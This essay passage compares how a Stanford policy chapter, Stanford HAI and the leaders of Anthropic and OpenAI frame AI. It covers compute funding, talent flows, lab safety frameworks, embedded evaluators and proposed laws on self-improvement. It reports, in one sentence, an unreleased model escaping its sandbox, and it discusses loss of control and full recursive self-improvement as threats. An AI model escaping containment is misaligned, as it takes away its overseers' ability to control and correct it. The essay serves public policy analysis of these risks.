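The chapter's case on compute begins with GPT-4, which OpenAI reportedly trained on 25,000 chips that cost $10,000 each, or $250 million before any other hardware. But the training took only about 100 days. If the chips last four years, the run used up about 7% of their life, or some $17 million worth. Staff, electricity and failed experiments would add to this, but the gap between the cost of buying chips and the cost of using them is still the best argument for a shared national facility, because a research group that needs a huge machine for three months should not have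 to buy one.

The 2025 chapter included a second comparison, which moved to the foreword in 2026. In 2024 Princeton announced that it would buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips for about $9 million, or $30,000 each. Meta planned to buy 350,000 of the same chips, more than a thousand times as many, for around $10 billion. If Princeton's 300 chips ran at the speed of those that trained GPT-4, they would need about 23 years to train that model. Princeton's chips were newer and faster, so the training would take less time, but still too long for a doctoral thesis.

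The proposed remedy is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academic and civil-society researchers shared compute, data and tools. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has run a pilot since January 2024. The chapter contrasts $2.6 billion for NAIRR over six years with more than $27 billion that technology companies invested in AI in 2023. The NAIRR figure averages about $433 million a year, so the companies' investment that year was about 62 times as large, compared with about ten times when the six-year total is used. The chapter also puts private investment in AI start-ups in 2024 at $150.79 billion, nearly 350 times NAIRR's annual average.

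### The $2.6 billion that Congress never authorised

The 2026 chapter wrongly states that the CREATE AI Act of 2025 authorised the $2.6 billion. The act is still a bill, and it specifies no sum. The 2025 edition correctly credited the figure to the NAIRR Task Force (2023), a group of twelve experts from universities, government and private organisations, and noted that an earlier version of the bill did not mention funding levels.

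According to MeriTalk's account of the task force's figures, three investments of $750 million, one every two years, would pay for $2.25 billion of computing and other resources. An outside operator would receive $55 million to $65 million a year, and evaluation would cost another $5 million a year. The six-year total would be $2.61 billion to $2.67 billion.

The bill's sponsors left out federal funding on purpose. To avoid "a massive new federal expenditure," they added a section allowing private donations when they reintroduced the bill in March 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025). The association, which represents the researchers who would benefit, warned that donations were unlikely to make up for the missing federal money and that NSF might have to take funds from its own budget.

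The House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB2385* (2025) showed no further action by early September. The replacement text before the committee is weaker than the original. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2385* (2025) would have required NSF to set up NAIRR within a year and reserve "a significant percentage" of its compute for projects on subjects such as safety, ethics and privacy. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) omits that reservation and makes NAIRR depend on NSF's director judging the pilot a success.

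Some federal support has arrived without the bill. In August, NSF announced $100 million for state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, less than a quarter of what the task force wanted for a single year. A new NSF centre will also help widen researchers' access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*). The government has pledged $5 billion for AI in federally backed research, but overall federal science funding is due to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

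### Who is eating the seed corn?

In 2022, 70.71% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry, 19.95% in universities and 0.76% in government. According to the chapter, this is because companies pay far more, decide faster and already own the computers, while academics must apply for comparatively small grants. The fear behind the seed-corn metaphor is that with fewer professors, universities will train fewer researchers, and companies will eventually run short of the people they now hire.

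The chapter uses "brain drain," a phrase that usually means people leaving a country, for two different movements. A graduate who leaves Stanford for OpenAI is lost to teaching but still works in America, while one who leaves for Beijing, London or Toronto is lost to both teaching and the country. The chart covers only the first movement. On the second, the chapter says that changes in immigration policy have driven top researchers away and deterred foreign students, but it gives no endnotes there. The claim may well be true, but a policymaker would want to know how many people it concerns.

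Stanford University's foreword argues that only government will pay for research with no foreseeable profit, because private investors reasonably want a return, and that such research led to the internet, GPS and the neural networks behind modern AI. It reports that federal research spending fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.66% in 2016. It also reports that China's spending on basic research is growing six times as fast as America's and would overtake it by about 2030 if the trends since 2012 continue. The history is persuasive, but the numbers are less so, because a smaller share of a much larger economy need not mean less money, and the 2016 figure was already a decade old.

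The foreword also cites a 2025 study by Amy Zegart, one of the co-chairs, and Emerson Johnston. They found that more than half of the leading researchers behind DeepSeek's breakthrough language model were educated and trained entirely in China. This is good evidence that China can now produce its own experts, but not that America is losing the ones it trains.

SETR also contains evidence for the opposing view, that company research serves the public too. The chapter cites the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry to show AI's importance, and part of that prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for predicting protein structures. The 2023 chapter credited the same company with predictions for proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19. Universities and companies also work together. A chart in the 2025 edition shows that such collaborations produced 21 notable models in 2023,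 compared with 15 from universities alone and 51 from industry alone.

The co-chairs concede that industry's growing role brings significant benefits. Their best reply is that somebody independent of the leading companies has to look for weaknesses in those companies' models, which requires both expertise and compute. This argument is stronger than the one about losing professors, but the revised CREATE AI Act supports it least, because the revision dropped the share reserved for safety research.

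### Facts and favoured policies

SETR has a rule against making recommendations, but its wording can still make some policies attractive. In the table below, the second column gives facts that the chapter reports, and the third gives the policy that its wording favors.

| Subject | Stated as fact | Wording, and the policy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Companies can spend far more on AI than universities can | National compute is a "critical" lever of influence: build more of it with public money |
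| China | Chinese developers release models that anyone can download | A "race" in which "containment" is failing: promote American products abroad |
| State laws | States have adopted differing rules | A "patchwork": replace it with one federal standard |
| Talent | Most new AI PhDs in 2022 joined companies | "Brain drain": raise research grants and admit more foreign researchers |

The entry on state laws is the most delicate, because the chapter presents both sides of that debate fairly but then adopts the critics' word, "patchwork", without attributing it to them. None of these policies is unreasonable, but an official could accept every fact in the table and still reject them. For example, the official might see differing state laws as a useful experiment, or a PhD who joins a company as a success for the university that trained her.

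## How does its framing differ from that of HAI and the frontier labs?

The chapter presents AI as a powerful but faulty technology in which the United States needs to lead. Fei-Fei Li, HAI's co-director, asks first whether AI improves people's lives. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits on their own industry in the autumn of 2026 because they fear people could lose control of AI.

### Which dangers come first

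Most of the seven weaknesses of AI that the chapter lists are ways AI does its job badly, and the main strategic concern it raises is China. One takeaway mentions cyberattacks, but only those against AI models. The labs worry more about cyberattacks that models carry out. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names three dangers: losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Loss of control means that a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop or correct it.

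Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), which they signed on 30 November, considers AI from commercial, national and human perspectives. The chapter's policy pages mostly take the national perspective.

Li, by contrast, sees AI as a tool. In the 2024 interview *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she said that tools "don't have independent values" and that the dangers come from people. She sorts AI's effects into those on the individual, the community and society. AI can take away a person's job or dignity, deepen bias between communities, and spread disinformation through a democracy. In 2025 she urged governments to base AI policy on "science,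 not science fiction."

If AI is only a tool, the remedy for misuse is better-behaved people, and loss of control sounds like a category mistake. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Li could fairly answer that tools malfunction and that people built the sandbox, but a tool that escapes containment calls for different precautions from one that gives a biased answer.

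Li does not dismiss severe risks. The report on frontier AI policy that she co-led for California's governor in 2025 called for more openness from developers, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. It also held that policy should account for dangers nobody has yet observed. She objects to speculation without evidence, and the report treats a well-founded forecast as evidence.

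### How fast AI is moving

The chapter predicts that AI will enter more people's work, or replace them, "within five to ten years." Amodei thinks in much shorter periods. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that four years before, AI models could hardly write a coherent line of code, but that they now do most of the programming at the big AI companies. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello.

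Amodei's main reason to expect more acceleration is recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI models to build better AI models. RSI comes in degrees. Companies have used AI for years to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. In the most extreme form, which Amodei calls "full RSI", a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human taking part in or understanding the process. He says that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon. Lifland (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

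HAI emphasises how slowly the rest of the world is catching up with AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, an HAI senior fellow, said he had never seen "such a gap between the capabilities and what's actually on the ground", according to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Future Is Still a Choice* (2026), an account of the institute's fall conference. The same month, HAI summarised the third report of AI100, a long-running study of AI and its effects, as describing a technology that had advanced faster than both expectations and governance. These are the views of Brynjolfsson and the AI100 panel, not HAI policy. HAI itself framed the conference around the idea that decisions about governance, work and education can turn AI's promise into wider public benefit.

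Amodei and Brynjolfsson can both be right, because Amodei describes what the best models can do and Brynjolfsson describes how little of that capability people use. Which matters more depends on the policy. Officials planning for unemployment need to know how many firms have adopted AI, while those worried about cyberattacks need to know what the best model can do, because one capable attacker is enough to cause harm.

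### Who should check the models

The chapter names the government institutes that study AI safety and calls the design of valid tests an open problem, but it does not say who should do the testing. Li said the public sector should. She gave the example of ibuprofen, saying that most people don't know how it works but trust it because public and private bodies have studied it and set standards for its use. She said HAI already compares language models but lacks the resources to do it as well as it would like.

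Amy Zegart, a co-chair of SETR, has also taken a position that the report leaves out. In October 2026 she discussed why frontier models need independent testing on a podcast with Colin Kahl, who directs Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power* (Morgan, 2026) summarises her concern that private companies increasingly hold the knowledge of the most advanced technology, leaving blind spots in national defence that could expose the country to a technological "Pearl Harbor" from a rival such as China. She and Kahl also discussed that summer's OpenAI–Hugging Face hack and its lessons about concentrated corporate power.

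The argument for independent testing is that a government that must ask a company what its model can do has no way of knowing when the company is mistaken. SETR's rule against recommendations doesn't apply to what Zegart says outside the report, but an official who read only the chapter would not learn that one of the people responsible for it thinks frontier models need independent tests.

The labs have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure workspace on site, conversations with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a procedure for disputes. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic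 has also started working with embedded evaluators. He wants a law requiring every frontier company to give such evaluators roughly the access an employee has.

That law would matter because a company that invites examiners voluntarily can stop doing so. Amodei also proposes mandatory tests by government agencies or government-licensed organisations. This is close to what Li wanted from the public sector in 2024, although she asked for the means to do the work rather than the power to compel it.

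### Before training and before release

Each lab has a procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous to develop further or release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The company makes these decisions internally. A group of its leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can accept or reject their advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

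A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers legal duties such as those in the EU's AI Act. The company says its own framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond the law.

Since September OpenAI has also argued for written justification during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a full argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, like those engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI concedes that an AI safety case will be hard to make as rigorous as those, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

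OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the precautions among three stages. In the first, researchers keep a new model in a sandbox. In the second, employees start using the model, and the company tests its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. In the third, the company releases the model and adds protection against misuse by the public. The labs think a model can be dangerous before any customer has seen it. The chapter considers AI only as something that customers, soldiers and workers use, and has no counterpart to the second stage.

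Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, resembles OpenAI's. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. It also calls for a review of the safety case before Google releases a model that has reached one of these levels.

Anthropic has recently relied more on delay. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails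 in new essay* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continues during the delay. The 14-day wait has a larger effect if the company keeps it up, because it adds time to every cycle in which one model helps build the next. In Lifland's model, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Both figures are uncertain model outputs, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. Even so, the six-week delay probably gains less time than the 14-day wait.

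### Binding rules, and where the labs disagree

The chapter describes rules in America and Europe without choosing among them. Li told her interviewer that policy can provide incentives and resources, and that she did not mean "regulation exclusively", but she did want rules for harm in areas such as health care, education and finance.

Amodei wants a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The government could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, but only through a defined administrative process. Companies also could not use a new model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later models for an initial 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend.

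*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes two further conditions. Federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. A company that only wanted a single lenient standard would be unlikely to ask for either.

OpenAI puts more weight on agreement between companies and countries. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) calls for shared global standards, measurements and ways to report incidents, with the United States in the lead. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

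The labs therefore disagree about what to limit. Amodei's waiting period restricts how a company uses a new model, while OpenAI's proposal restricts how far models may surpass people. OpenAI also lists building an automated AI researcher among its main goals, while Amodei would use the law to restrain the self-improvement that such a researcher could speed up. Their positions partly overlap, because OpenAI also wants people to stay involved in self-improvement and Amodei objects only to self-improvement without them. But a regulator would have to decide how much human involvement is enough, and neither company has said how to measure it.

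The industry's shared commitments are so far voluntary. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Google was one of them and that the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei's proposals would replace self-policing with an outside authority.

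Anthropic is more hawkish about chip exports to China than the chapter is. The chapter suggests that export controls may be losing their effect, whereas Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to keep them and supports three bills that would tighten them. He also seeks cooperation with China on safety.

### What government should fund

The clearest candidate for public funding in the chapter is computing power for universities, provided through NAIRR. Li has also campaigned for this and sat on the task force that planned NAIRR. She supports it because public research produces discoveries, trains people, and supplies assessments that the public can trust. She would also spend more on AI education in schools and for adults, because she thinks ignorance of the technology leads to despair.

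The size of HAI's grants shows why she looks to government. In November it awarded $3.5 million to seven research teams, an average of $500,000 each. At $10,000 per chip, the $3.5 million would buy 350 of the chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4. OpenAI reportedly used about 25,000.

Amodei's five principles for legislation do not include research funding. They would still cost public money, because an agency that can test and block frontier models needs skilled staff and its own compute. NAIRR and Amodei's proposed regulator would therefore compete with each other and with the labs for many of the same people.

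### Why the three differ

The framings differ partly because the chapter describes the field in September 2025, while the labs' proposals respond to events in the summer of 2026. The review also covers ten technologies, so it has less room to discuss any one danger than a company writing about its single product.

SETR naturally emphasizes rivalry between states, since Rice and Zegart come from foreign policy and are now writing their second book together on political risk. Their premise that America must lead is also in tension with any proposal to slow down. Amodei tries to hold both views. He rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but argues that the United States can slow down somewhat and still stay ahead.

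HAI includes economists, doctors and lawyers as well as computer scientists, and most of them study AI after it has reached the public. Li has worked in health care for years and has cared for ailing parents for three decades. Someone with that experience will think about uses such as detecting a patient's fall before the possibility of an AI system designing its successor.

The labs know things that Stanford does not, because they see models months before release. But they have products to sell, and when they warn that a product is dangerously powerful, they are also claiming that it is powerful. Amodei's November essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Strict rules may benefit large companies that already meet them. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators.

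Commercial interest does not explain everything, though, since Lifland and Mowshowitz have no frontier model to sell and both think the labs' proposals are too weak. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also requires it to race. Amodei admits that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field. If self-interest has shaped the labs' position, it most likely shows in their refusal to stop.

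### Does the chapter underplay the gravest risks?

The chapter says that harm will come from "current AI limitations and future advances", but the problems it lists are almost all current limitations. Some dangers grow as those limitations disappear. A model that hallucinates less and remembers more is a better assistant, but it is also more useful to someone planning a cyberattack. An official who takes the chapter's seven weaknesses as the whole problem could reasonably conclude that AI becomes safer as it gets more capable. The labs have concluded the opposite about their own models, and OpenAI paused frontier training because of what one of its models did.

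Li's work suggests the reply that biased software and lost jobs already harm people, and that the agencies overseeing medicine or banking can act on these problems without first settling what a superintelligence might do. Alarming stories can also distract people from learning to use the technology well. Public research provides the independent scrutiny of companies' models that SETR's co-chairs ask for. The labs' plans also depend on measurement, because a rule that blocks a model above some level of capability is only as good as the test for that level. The chapter is right that valid tests remain an unsolved problem.

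The reply justifies the space the chapter gives to present harms and to universities, but not the omission of loss of control and dangerous capabilities, since publicly funded researchers would also need to test for those. The chapter includes an example about a salmon farmer's camera, and a paragraph on each of these dangers would have taken little more space.
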